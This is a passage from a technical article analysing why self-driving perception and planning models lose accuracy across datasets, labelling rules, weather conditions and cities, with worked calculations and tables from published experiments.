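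| Move | Lidar, direct transfer | Camera, direct transfer | Camera, with DG-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 45% | 7% | 54% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 65% | 7% | 64% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 38% | 19% | 48% |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 58% | 25% | 67% |

Without correction, the camera detector does much worse than the lidar detectors, although its test is more lenient in some ways. A detection counts as correct if the centre of its box is close enough on the ground, so the camera detector isn't penalised for errors in box size, which greatly reduce lidar detectors' scores. Because of this difference, the last column doesn't show that a corrected camera detector transfers as well as a lidar one.

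The reasons for the loss also differ. In the Bosch experiment, most of the loss on the sparser lidar remained after retraining. In CamShift, the SUV-trained detectors scored an average of 22 points lower on the subcompact than on the SUV, and retraining recovered 18.5 of those points. A new camera position mainly invalidates what the detector has learned about geometry. A developer who knows the camera's focal length, height and angle can correct part of that without collecting data in the new city.

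## Experiments and comparisons on labelling rules

A detector's score measures how well its boxes match the boxes people drew on the test data. If the people who labelled the training data followed different rules, the score can fall even though the detector finds every object. When a detector is trained on one public dataset and tested on another, the drop in its score includes this loss as well as losses from differences in sensors and streets. But a robotaxi company expanding to a new city would normally keep its own labelling rules, so this part of the drop may not occur there.

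### How a rule lowers a score

Suppose the labellers in the source city draw boxes that touch a car on every side, while those in the target city leave 10 centimetres of padding on every side. A car of average KITTI size is 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high, so its padded box measures 4.1 × 1.8 × 1.7 metres. The tight box lies entirely inside the padded one, so the IoU is again the ratio of their sizes:

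- From above: (3.9 × 1.6) / (4.1 × 1.8) = 6.24 / 7.38 ≈ 0.85
- In 3D: (3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5) / (4.1 × 1.8 × 1.7) = 9.36 / 12.55 ≈ 0.75

A detector that draws the tight box perfectly loses a quarter of its 3D IoU when scored against the padded label. It still passes the usual threshold of 0.7, but with little room for other errors. If its box is also 30 centimetres too far forward, the IoU is 0.86 against the tight label and 0.68 against the padded one, so it passes only with the tight label. Smaller objects lose more. For a pedestrian of average KITTI size, 10 centimetres of padding reduces the IoU to 0.54.

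Rules about which objects to label can lower measured accuracy even more. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, lists 36,111 labelled cycles in nuImages, a camera dataset from the makers of nuScenes, and 77.6% of them have no rider. If the labellers of a test set containing these cycles marked only those with riders, a detector that found every cycle would have more than three quarters of its boxes counted as errors.

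Merged classes limit a score in a similar way. Waymo's single vehicle class includes trucks and buses, so a detector that learned only cars will miss some of the labelled objects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues count an average of 11 cars, 2.2 trucks and 0.5 buses per scan in nuScenes. If these formed one class, a detector that found every car and nothing else would have a recall of 11 / 13.7, or 80%, and its AP could not exceed about 80. In ONCE, which has fewer trucks per car, the limit would be about 94.

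### How the rules differ

*Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of five real and two synthetic datasets. The table gives the findings for four of the real datasets, covering the 2D boxes drawn on camera images. Mapillary Vistas is a collection of street images with detailed outlines of objects.

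| Dataset | Rider and bicycle | Hidden parts of an object | Origin of the 2D boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | One box | Left out | Labellers |
| nuImages | One box | Estimated and included | Labellers |
| Cityscapes | Two boxes | Left out | Calculated from outlines |
| Mapillary Vistas | Two boxes | Left out | Calculated from outlines |

Leaving out the hidden parts of an object can halve its 2D box. If a van hides the rear half of a car seen from the side, a nuImages box covers the whole car and a Waymo box covers only the front half, so the two boxes have an IoU of 0.5. This matters less for 3D boxes, which normally cover the whole object.

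Waymo's labellers skip parked bicycles, while those of nuImages and Mapillary Vistas include them. Waymo also instructs its labellers to label a person getting onto a bicycle as a cyclist once that person reaches the riding position.

Two datasets can also have the same average box size for different reasons. The average cyclist box is as low in nuScenes as in ONCE, whose boxes leave out the rider. Liao and colleagues describe the nuScenes instructions as similar to those for nuImages, whose boxes include any rider, so the low average in nuScenes probably comes from bicycles without riders. A correction based on average size would treat the two datasets alike, but a detector trained on one would still draw the wrong box around a moving cyclist in the other.

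Datasets also need a rule for parts that stick out. Waymo's boxes around construction vehicles include the hydraulic arm, but those in nuImages don't. For cars, the usual question is whether to include the side mirrors. *Annotation Instructions*, a guide from the labelling company Kognic, gives excluding them as its example of a rule a customer might set. If the mirrors stick out 10 centimetres on each side of a car 1.8 metres wide, boxes with and without them have an IoU of 0.90.

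Anyone using lidar data also has to decide how many points an object needs before it counts. MMDetection3D, a toolkit for training 3D detectors, generally accepts a nuScenes box if it contains at least one lidar or radar point. A box with one radar point and no lidar points therefore counts, although a lidar detector has no points from which to detect it. The average pedestrian box contains 12 lidar points in nuScenes and 155 in KITTI, so a stricter minimum would probably remove many more pedestrians from nuScenes than from KITTI. Differences in maximum range are easier to remove, because a common cut-off can be applied, such as the 70 metres in Wang and colleagues' tests.

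Class lists differ even for ordinary vehicles. *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, by Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), finds that Waymo's vehicle class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. One of the nine is the police vehicle, which Cityscapes labellers would class as a car or a motorcycle. The supplement to the dataset paper *nuScenes* (2020) merges rigid and articulated buses for scoring and drops ambulances and police vehicles. If a detector trained elsewhere reports an ambulance as a truck, that detection has no ground-truth box to match.

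Some newer datasets make such comparisons easier. *Mixed Signals* (2025), for example, includes the full instructions to its annotators in an appendix.

### Relabelling images by hand

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of some of these differences directly. Expert annotators resized or removed the existing boxes in 389 images from three datasets to follow another dataset's rules. The researchers then scored the original labels against the new ones, as if the original labels were a detector's output. The images didn't change, so the result is roughly what a detector would score under the new rules if it reproduced its training labels perfectly.

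Liao and colleagues also used TIDE, an error-analysis tool that estimates how much each type of error lowers AP. It assesses each type separately, so the losses don't add up to the total. For the comparisons with Waymo, they merged motorcyclists, bicyclists and bicycles into one cyclist class.

| Original labels | New rules | Images | Score of original labels | AP lost to badly fitting boxes | AP lost to boxes around unlabelled objects |
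|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, ten classes | nuImages | 114 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Mapillary Vistas, cyclists | Waymo | 125 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| nuImages, cyclists | Waymo | 150 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

Labels that followed the new rules exactly would score 100. The nuImages boxes fit well, but the annotators removed about nine in ten of them, largely because of Waymo's rule on parked bicycles. Only about 21 cyclists remained in the 150 images, so the score of 24.3 is imprecise. For Mapillary Vistas, both the box shapes and the choice of objects were wrong.

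The nuScenes result has a different cause. The two datasets used the same sensors and similar instructions, but Liao and colleagues projected the 3D boxes in nuScenes onto the images, and the projected boxes are often larger than the visible object. A lidar test that compares 3D boxes directly would not have this problem.

These scores show that differences in labelling rules alone can remove most of a detector's score in bad cases, but not how large the loss typically is. Cyclists are probably among the worst cases because the definition of a cyclist varies between datasets, while most datasets' rules would produce roughly the same box around an unobstructed car.

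### Translating labels automatically

Hand relabelling is too slow for whole datasets, so Liao and colleagues built a method that does it automatically, *label-guided pseudo-labelling*:

1. One network learns from the source data to propose boxes in the source's style, and applies this to the target's images.
2. A second network learns to turn these boxes into the target's true boxes, and to judge whether the target's labellers would have marked the object at all.
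3. The second network then processes the source's own labels, reshaping some boxes and dropping others.
4. A new detector trains on the target data and the translated source data together.

The last two columns of the next table use the same images, so any difference between them comes from the labels. The figures are mAP on the target, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Source and target | Detector | Target data only | Source added, original labels | Source added, translated labels |
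|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to nuImages | YOLOv3 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| nuScenes to nuImages | Faster R-CNN | 30.9 | 41.3 | 42.6 |
| Vistas and nuImages to Waymo, cyclists | YOLOv3 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Vistas and nuImages to Waymo, cyclists | Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 31.1 | 32.7 |

Adding the source data helped even with the wrong labels. Translating the labels accounted for about half of the total gain for YOLOv3, but only 11% and 18% for Faster R-CNN. Across all tests, including two with synthetic source images, translation raised mAP by an average of 1.88 points. The average gain was larger at a single IoU threshold of 0.75 (2.65 points), as expected if many of the original boxes were slightly the wrong shape.

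In two of the scenarios, Liao and colleagues also compared translation with two methods that leave the labels unchanged and make the detector's internal features more similar across datasets. Translation scored 1.6 and 1.2 points higher on average. In those scenarios, correcting the labels helped more than compensating for differences in how the images looked.

All of these gains are smaller than the losses in the hand-relabelling test, partly because every detector here also trained on target data with the right labels and could learn the target's rules from them. In direct transfer, a detector has no such examples. The translation was also far from perfect. On the relabelled nuScenes images, the translated labels scored 44.4, up from 24.4 for the original labels.

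Kennerley and colleagues extended the idea to datasets with different class lists. Their method can split one Waymo cyclist box into the separate rider and bicycle boxes that Cityscapes requires. They used 3,000 images each from Cityscapes, nuImages and Waymo's data, trained a detector on all three datasets, and tested it on each. With translated labels, it scored 59.6 AP on Cityscapes, 41.5 on nuImages and 47.9 on Waymo's data.

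A detector trained only on the target scored 55.2, 39.2 and 44.6, but it had fewer images to learn from. A fairer comparison is with a detector trained on the same extra images after a target-trained model had relabelled them from scratch. It scored 56.9, 40.6 and 45.6, so translating the existing labels gave scores 0.9 to 2.7 points higher than discarding them. The gain was smallest on nuImages, perhaps because the label "vehicle" gives little information about which of nine classes a vehicle belongs to. *Mind the Gap*, a later paper on the same method, reports gains of up to 8.4 AP over baseline methods.

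### Could labelling explain part of the car-size effect?

The relabelling experiments used 2D boxes, so their results can't be applied to the 3D tests, where car size seemed to cause most of the loss in accuracy between KITTI and Waymo's data. Loosely drawn boxes could still account for part of that loss.

Wang and colleagues checked the boxes against the lidar points and found a tight fit, which is the main evidence against the idea that labellers padded every box. Padding would have left a visible margin between the boxes and the points.

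A lidar scan usually contains points from only the near sides of a car, so a box can fit those points closely and still extend too far on the other side, unless the labeller used scans from other angles. Checking how closely boxes fit the points also can't reveal every difference in the labelling rules. A box drawn out to the side mirrors would also look tight, because it would touch the outermost points.

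Comparing box sizes with German and American car sales figures can help narrow down which labelling rules might differ. The difference between the cars on sale matches the height gap between the average Waymo and KITTI boxes, but leaves 35 centimetres of the width gap and 16 of the length gap unexplained. Including mirrors in Waymo's boxes but not in KITTI's would explain some of the extra width while adding almost nothing to the other dimensions, though it would probably not account for all 35 centimetres. Uniform padding doesn't fit because it would add the same amount to all three dimensions. KITTI's older cars and the trucks in Waymo's vehicle class may explain some of the remaining difference.

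If the average KITTI and Waymo boxes differed in width only as much as the cars on sale do, their IoU would be 0.69 instead of 0.57. The width difference that sales figures don't explain, whatever its cause, therefore lowers IoU by about 0.12.

Statistical normalization, Wang and colleagues' correction for average car size, recovered about two thirds of the gap between KITTI and Waymo's data. Because a single correction worked this well, the difference between the two datasets must be fairly uniform across cars. Liao and colleagues tried a 2D version on nuScenes boxes, and it reduced the boxes' agreement with the relabelled ones from 24.4 to 6.5. Those boxes were too large by amounts that varied with the object and the view, so no single correction could fix them. The uniform difference between KITTI and Waymo's data fits both a real difference in car size and a simple labelling rule about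 mirrors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have the same people box cars from both datasets under one set of instructions, then repeat the transfer tests with the new labels.

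## Experiments on light, weather and season

A developer can take its own cameras, lidars and labelling rules to a new city, but the light, weather and plants there will still be different. Researchers have studied these factors while keeping the place fixed, either by driving the same route in different conditions or by changing the conditions in a simulator.

### How latitude and climate change a recording

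At noon on the December solstice, the sun's height above the horizon in most of the northern hemisphere is

90° − latitude − 23.4°

At noon on the December solstice, the sun is 24.2 degrees above the horizon in Boston (42.4° north) and 65.3 degrees above it in Singapore (1.3° north). A car 1.5 metres tall then casts a shadow 3.3 metres long in Boston and 0.7 metres long in Singapore. Boston's sun also spends longer near the horizon, where it can shine straight into a camera. It is less than 15 degrees high for nearly four of about nine hours of daylight that day, compared with a little over two of twelve in Singapore.

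Twilight lasts longer at higher latitudes because the sun sets at a shallower angle. At the equinoxes, the sun takes about 24 / cos(latitude) minutes to sink from the horizon to 6 degrees below it, or 24 minutes in Singapore and 32 in Boston.

Climate affects camera images in other ways. Wet roads reflect headlights and traffic signals, snow covers lane markings and kerbs, and dust reduces contrast. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 survey, also mentions iced glass, dirty windshields and moving wipers.

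Plants differ by season as well as by region. A tree that hides a stop sign in Boston in July may leave it visible in January, while most trees in Singapore keep their leaves all year. Michigan State University's *Data initiative makes autonomous vehicles safer in all four seasons* reports that blowing leaves can disrupt a vehicle's navigation. A camera model that learned to recognise the edge of the road by green grass may do worse where the ground is brown or red. Lidar models don't receive colour, but leaves block both laser pulses and a camera's view.

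### The same roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow or darkness, then recorded the same routes again on clear days. They kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, so the dataset doesn't represent average weather. Annotators labelled 4,006 images, about 1,000 for each condition, using the clear-day image of the same scene to identify what was hard to see.

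The task is *semantic segmentation*, which assigns a class such as road, person or vegetation to every pixel. The score is the IoU between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over 19 classes (mIoU). The table gives the mIoU of one network, DeepLabv3+, after training on different sets of images.

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear days) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
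| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The Cityscapes-trained network has a transfer gap of 34.2 points at night, 28.5 in snow and about 23 in fog and rain. These gaps also include the effects of a different place and camera. The 2021 version of ACDC has no labels for its clear-day images, so it can't show how well the network would have done on the same Swiss roads in good weather.

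The other four versions of the network were trained and tested in Switzerland, with the same camera model and labelling rules. When a version trained in fog, rain or snow is tested in another of those conditions, the average transfer gap is 7.6 points, compared with 25.0 for the Cityscapes-trained network in the same three conditions. Location alone may not explain the difference, because the clear weather in Cityscapes may differ more from fog, rain and snow than those conditions differ from one another.

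Night images seem to be harder than images from other conditions, which would explain why the night-trained network scores higher by day than the other networks do at night. Sakaridis and colleagues instead conclude from these scores that what a network learns at night transfers better to other conditions than what it learns in those conditions transfers to night. The transfer gaps don't support this conclusion because they are similar in both directions, averaging 17.6 points for moves to night and 16.3 for moves from night. Some of both gaps may also come from the windshield, since the camera was behind it in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night.

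A network that scores higher in clear weather can still score lower in adverse conditions. When trained on Cityscapes, HRNet fell from 80.4 on that dataset to 35.3 on ACDC, while the older DeepLabv2 fell from 65.1 to 38.0. HRNet scored 75.0 on ACDC after training on it, so most of the loss came from a lack of suitable training images. Training HRNet on both datasets gave about the same scores as training on each alone, with 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

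DeepLabv3+ networks recognised some objects poorly even when they were trained and tested on the same condition. They scored 54.4 for traffic signs at night and at least 71.7 in the other conditions. Their score for people was lowest in fog, at 53.5, probably because fog reduces contrast and distant people cover few pixels. Their score for pavements was lowest in snow, which makes pavements and roads look alike.

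### Changing the conditions in simulation

For *SHIFT* (2022), Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to generate driving scenes in eight locations. They chose the weather, time of day and traffic density independently, so that traffic would be similar on average in every condition. They trained camera models only on clear daytime scenes and tested them on the rest. The table gives the scores of an object detector (Faster R-CNN) and a segmentation network (DRN-D).

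| Test condition | Detection, mAP | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 46.9 | 83.6 |
| Overcast day | 41.1 | 79.4 |
| Rainy day | 41.3 | 54.6 |
| Foggy day | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Clear dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 60.8 |
| Clear night | 15.4 | 42.8 |

Night caused the largest loss in both tasks, but rain lowered the detector's score by 5.6 points and the segmentation network's by 29.0. A loss measured on one type of model may therefore be a poor predictor of the loss on another. The comparison has no models trained on the other conditions, so these losses are drops from the clear-day score rather than transfer gaps.

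The loss also depends on how the model is trained. In a separate test with smaller images, Sun, Segu and colleagues trained a segmentation network to also outline individual objects. This raised its clear-day score from 69.1 to 74.8, but raised its average score in the other conditions much more, from 24.9 to 45.1. Neither version was trained on images from those conditions.

SHIFT's conditions partly overlap. Its rain settings also add clouds, water on the road and a little fog, so the losses in rain can't be attributed to falling rain alone. Its night scenes place the sun between 2 and 5 degrees below the horizon, which would be twilight in a real city.

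To check the simulation, Sun, Segu and colleagues repeated the tests on BDD100K, a dataset of American dashcam images. They report similar trends in detection and segmentation, but the match was less close when they measured *calibration error*, the difference between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. For an ordinary segmentation network, the error was:

| Test condition | SHIFT | BDD100K |
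|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Rain | 64.3% | 7.7% |
| Fog | 48.8% | 9.7% |
| Night | 64.7% | 48.6% |

Night greatly increased the error in both SHIFT, which is simulated, and BDD100K, which is real. Rain did so only in SHIFT, where it may be harsher than most of the rain in BDD100K. The BDD100K result for fog is weak evidence, because Sakaridis and colleagues found only 23 foggy images among the dataset's 10,000 images labelled for segmentation, and judged many of the labels for bad conditions unreliable.

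### Weather and lidar

SHIFT also includes a simulated 128-beam lidar, but the comparisons above use only camera images. Fog, rain and snow affect real lidars much more than darkness does.

For *Boreas*, Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) drove a route in Toronto repeatedly for a year with a 128-beam lidar, a camera and a radar. In falling snow, the lidar scans filled with points from snowflakes, while the radar data changed little. The team labelled 3D boxes only in sunny weather, so the recordings can't show how much accuracy a detector loses in snow.

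Many other repeated-route datasets mainly test *localization*, a vehicle's ability to work out its own position. Oxford RobotCar contains about 100 drives, totalling 1,000 kilometres, across different seasons. The Technical University of Munich's *4Seasons Dataset* covers more than 350 kilometres in nine environments, by day and night. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Boreas, recorded nine routes and found that many methods for tracking a vehicle's movement and position did much worse on the harder ones. Good results on one repeated route may therefore not hold on other roads, even if that route was recorded in every season.

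In *MSU-4S*, Kent and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing detection directly by recording nearly every scene in four seasons with lidar, camera and radar. They report that the change in conditions strongly affected both 2D and 3D detection.

In initial tests, Richter and colleagues found the same inference and training gaps between weather conditions as between their two lidars. Rain reduces the number of lidar points on each object, and retraining can't restore the missing ones.

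Tests on snow often change the lidar and the location along with the weather, which makes their effects hard to separate. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), or CADC, contains winter recordings from the Waterloo region of Canada, labelled with 3D boxes. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), the detector PV-RCNN did poorly in snow after training on 4,000 clear-weather scans from KITTI or nuScenes. Replacing half of these with CADC scans greatly improved its scores for every class, and training only on CADC scans improved them further. The paper attributes the gains to learning about snow, but the CADC scans also gave the detector examples of the test data's lidar, cars and labels.

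*Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) shows that snowy datasets differ considerably from KITTI in ways other than weather. Cars in CADC are larger than KITTI's, farther away on average and covered by fewer lidar points. The paper attributes the lower point count to CADC's 32-beam lidar. Cars in WADS-3D, another snowy dataset, are also farther away than KITTI's but have more points on average. A lower score on CADC than on KITTI therefore doesn't measure the effect of snow alone.

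### Sun height and plants in different regions

ACDC, Boreas and MSU-4S vary the hour, weather or season on fixed routes, and SHIFT varies the weather and hour in fixed simulated locations. None of them isolates the difference in sun height or vegetation between two regions.

SHIFT could be used to test how the sun's height affects accuracy, because it sets the time of day by the sun's angle. Its main results count all angles from 5 to 90 degrees as daytime, which includes midwinter noon in both Boston (24 degrees) and Singapore (65 degrees). Testing a model on the same simulated streets at those two angles would isolate the effect of the sun's height.

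The effect of vegetation is harder to test. Summer and winter recordings of one route can show how leaf loss affects a model, although light and weather also change between them. Comparing seasons also leaves untested how a model trained among maples would perform among palms. A simulator could replace the plants and soil while keeping the streets and traffic the same, but the result would depend on how realistic the new plants were.

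### From a loss per condition to a loss per city

Two cities can differ in how often a condition occurs and in what it looks like. Suppose a detector trained only on clear days has the accuracy losses measured in SHIFT, and a developer moves it from city A to city B. The shares of driving in this example are invented.

| Condition | Loss, points | Share in A | Share in B | Change in share × loss |
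|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0 | 74% | 46% | 0 |
| Rainy day | 5.6 | 5% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Foggy day | 25.9 | 1% | 4% | 0.8 |
| Clear night | 31.5 | 20% | 35% | 4.7 |

The detector would score about 6.1 points lower in city B, mostly because of the extra driving at night. Fog lowers the score almost as much as darkness does, but it adds little to the drop because it remains rare. This estimate is approximate because a model's score on a mixed set of images is not exactly the average of its scores on each condition.

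It also assumes that each condition causes the same loss in both cities. If night driving cost 5 points more in city B because its streets had fewer lamps, the score would fall by another 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 points. If unfamiliar plants and light cost 4 points on clear days, that would add 0.46 × 4 = 1.84. The full difference is the sum over all conditions of

(share in B − share in A) × loss in A + share in B × (loss in B − loss in A)

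Repeated routes and simulations can estimate the losses needed for the first term. The second requires measurements in both cities.

A model trained on city A's full mix of conditions would probably lose less accuracy when the frequency of those conditions changes. In ACDC, HRNet trained on all four conditions scored 65.3 at night and an average of 76.2 in the other three, a difference of about 11 points. If the detector in the example scored 11 points lower at night instead of 31.5, the additional night driving would lower its overall score by 1.6 points instead of 4.7.

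The calculation is least reliable for conditions that never occur in the source city. A developer moving from Singapore to Boston has no Singapore recordings of snow to measure how much accuracy its model loses. It could use an estimate from ACDC, but those snow scenes are from Switzerland, and Sakaridis and colleagues chose them because the snow was severe.

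## One fleet recorded in several cities

A condition such as darkness may reduce a model's accuracy more in one city than in another. To test this, researchers need recordings from both cities made with the same sensors and labelled by the same rules. Waymo's dataset, nuScenes and nuPlan provide such recordings. Even then, the roads, traffic and drivers all change at once from city to city, and often the amount of training data does too.

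Four such comparisons cover a detector, several end-to-end models and a planner:

| Recordings | Trained in | Tested in | Model's input | Side of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | San Francisco or the suburbs | The other | Lidar | Right in both |
| nuScenes | Boston | Three districts of Singapore | Cameras | Right, then left |
| nuPlan | Boston, Las Vegas and Singapore | Pittsburgh | Cameras, with or without lidar | Mostly right, then right |
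| nuPlan | Boston or Singapore | The other | Map and nearby vehicles | Changes |

### San Francisco and the suburbs

Sun and colleagues split Waymo's dataset into a San Francisco part and a suburban part that combines Phoenix and Mountain View. They trained the lidar detector PointPillars on each part and on both together, then tested all three versions on validation scenes from each part. They scored the results with APH, a version of AP that gives less credit for a correct box if its heading is wrong.

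| Trained on | Vehicles, suburbs | Vehicles, San Francisco | Pedestrians, suburbs | Pedestrians, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 44.0 | 42.5 | 20.6 | 29.7 |
| San Francisco | 36.7 | 49.2 | 19.9 | 47.6 |
| Both | 45.3 | 50.3 | 25.7 | 46.0 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat larger differences, which don't match these scores.)

For vehicles, the transfer gap is 7.3 points in the suburbs and 6.7 in San Francisco. But compared with its own score at home, the San Francisco detector drops by 12.5 points in the suburbs, while the suburban detector drops by only 1.5 in San Francisco. The detector trained on both parts also scores lower in the suburbs, so vehicles there are probably harder to detect, perhaps because more of them are far away. This difference in difficulty increases the San Francisco detector's drop and offsets most of the suburban detector's.

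The transferred detectors keep 83% and 86% of the score of a locally trained one. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, a detector trained on KITTI kept only 18% on Waymo's data, while detectors moved between Lyft's data and Waymo's, which come partly from neighbouring towns, kept 78% and 82%. The two papers use different detectors and scores, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that, within one fleet's data, moving a detector between San Francisco and the suburban scenes, about three quarters of which come from Phoenix, can lower its score about as much as moving it between Lyft's data and Waymo's, where the fleet and the labels change too.

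Differences in the amount of data explain part of the suburban detector's loss on vehicles in San Francisco, but not the San Francisco detector's loss in the suburbs. The two parts have similar numbers of training scenes, 409 and 389, but San Francisco has 2.9 million labelled vehicles and the suburbs have 1.9 million. Sun and colleagues also trained PointPillars on random portions of the whole dataset. Its vehicle score was 41.0 with 30% of the scenes, 45.8 with 50% and 49.4 with all of them. Interpolating between these scores suggests that training on 1.9 million vehicles instead of 2.9 million lowers the score by about 3 points, which is nearly half of the suburban detector's gap in San Francisco. The San Francisco detector trained on more vehicles than the suburban one and still did worse in the suburbs, so a shortage of examples can't explain its gap.

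For pedestrians, by contrast, a shortage of training examples could account for nearly all of the accuracy a detector loses in San Francisco when it is trained on the suburbs instead. The suburbs have 210,000 labelled pedestrians for training, against 2.0 million in San Francisco. A random tenth of the whole dataset contains about 221,000. When Sun and colleagues trained on such a tenth, the pedestrian score on the combined validation set fell from 43.0 to 27.7, a loss of 36%. Training on the suburbs instead of San Francisco lowered the score in San Francisco from 47.6 to 29.7, a loss of 38%. The place may also have some effect, because the suburban detector had almost five times as many scenes as the one trained on a random tenth and still lost slightly more.

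The suburban results for pedestrians show the opposite problem. The San Francisco detector scores 5.8 points below the detector trained on both parts, but only 0.7 points below the suburban detector. The smaller gap understates the loss in transfer because the suburban detector was trained on too few pedestrians to be a good reference.

These scenes differ in traffic density as well as place. At about 200 frames per Waymo scene, the training data average 35 vehicles and 24 pedestrians per frame in San Francisco, and 24 vehicles and 3 pedestrians in the suburbs. Crowding changes how often one object hides another and how far away a typical object is. To separate density from place, researchers could test both detectors only on frames with similar numbers of objects at similar distances. They could also give each detection the true size of its vehicle, as *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*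 did between datasets, to see whether suburban vehicles are simply larger.

### From Boston to three districts of Singapore

The nuScenes comparison uses SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that detects objects, predicts a map and plans a path from camera images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* trained it only on Boston recordings, which make up 55.8% of the nuScenes training set, then tested it in Boston and in three districts of Singapore.

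The path error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that would hit something in the recording. The last two columns give the results after the model adjusted itself during the test.

| Test area | Path error, m | Collision rate | Path error after adjustment, m | Collision rate after adjustment |
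|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01% | – | – |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45% | 0.90 | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10% | 0.98 | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51% | 1.25 | 0.47% |

The data from all three Singapore districts was recorded with the same sensor rig, in left-hand traffic and under the same national traffic law, so none of these can explain why the path error is 0.26 metres larger in Holland Village than in One-North. This difference is more than half the 0.45-metre increase from Boston to One-North.

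Speed could produce such a difference even if the model drove equally well everywhere. If a planner misjudges the human driver's speed by 10%, its predicted position after two seconds is off by 1.7 metres at 30 km/h and by 2.8 metres at 50 km/h, so the same relative mistake can produce a larger path error in a district with faster roads. The layout of the streets, the number of parked cars and the share of night driving may also differ between districts.

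The collision rates don't follow the path errors. One-North and Queenstown have almost the same path error, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. Low rates like these can depend on very few events. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames, so in a district with 25 test scenes, a collision rate of 0.1% would mean a collision in one frame.

The researchers also tested the Boston-trained model on Singapore scenes in which vehicles interact strongly. Its path error there was 0.84 metres, lower than the average in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15%. A small path error can still cause a crash if other vehicles are close. These scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so they add less than 0.06 percentage points to the overall collision rate. Unless they are concentrated in one or two districts, they account for little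 of the difference between One-North and Queenstown.

The adjustment changed only the scale and offset values in some of the model's normalization layers, 7,680 of its 86 million parameters, and used no labels. One part of the objective rewards more confident object detections, and the other compares the planned position with the position the car reached. The adjustment removed 36% of the increase in path error in One-North, 21% in Queenstown and 10% in Holland Village. The model can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without learning new rules or maps, but the result doesn't show whether the adjustment corrects for how the streets look or how fast people drive on them.

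### Streets already in the training data

The Boston score may be too high to be a fair baseline, because the model could have seen the same streets in training. A standard test set contains different drives from the training set, but the drives often pass the same places. The paper on test-time adaptation doesn't state whether the Boston test streets also occur in its training data, but if it used the standard nuScenes split, most of them probably do. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the standard nuScenes training and test sets overlap geographically by about 85%.

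Poh and colleagues removed this overlap by training SparseDrive on both Boston and Singapore but keeping the training and test streets separate. Its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The test scenes changed along with the training scenes, so harder test scenes could explain part of the increase.

If unfamiliar streets in a familiar city add about 0.15 metres, they could account for a fifth to a third of the increase from Boston to the Singapore districts. Collision rates give less support to any explanation based on the city, because the rate on unfamiliar streets in familiar cities was higher than in any of the three Singapore districts.

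The same experiment suggests that much of the increase in path error comes from the lack of Singapore training data, rather than from Singapore being harder. Without a Singapore-trained SparseDrive, this has to be estimated from the model trained on both cities with the usual division, whose error over test scenes from both was also 0.61 metres. If half of those scenes came from Boston and the error there was 0.5 metres, the error in Singapore would be about 0.72 metres, well below 1.06. A model trained without Singapore data lacks familiarity with the test streets as well as anything it would have learned about the city in general.

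The local detectors in Waymo's comparison may also have benefited from streets they had seen in training. Sun and colleagues reserved separate areas for Waymo's official test set, but they compared San Francisco with the suburbs on the validation set and don't say that its streets were separate from the training streets. When Poh and colleagues split nuScenes so that the training and evaluation streets didn't overlap, SparseDrive's detection score fell from 41.8 to 32.8 mAP. This shows that object detection can benefit from familiar streets, though a lidar detector may rely less on recognising a place than a camera model like SparseDrive does.

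### Leaving Pittsburgh out

Poh and colleagues also removed one city from the training data and kept everything else the same. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end models built from recordings in the four nuPlan cities. A model plans a path for a recorded scene, and a simulator runs that path while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on collisions, progress, comfort and whether the vehicle stays on the road.

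Three models were each trained with and without the Pittsburgh scenes, which make up 9.2% of the training set. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras, and Ego-MLP uses neither and plans from the vehicle's recent motion.

| Model | Pittsburgh score, trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without it | Loss in Pittsburgh | Loss in the other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
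| DiffusionDrive | 85.8 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| LTF | 79.4 | 68.8 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| Ego-MLP | 55.4 | 52.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
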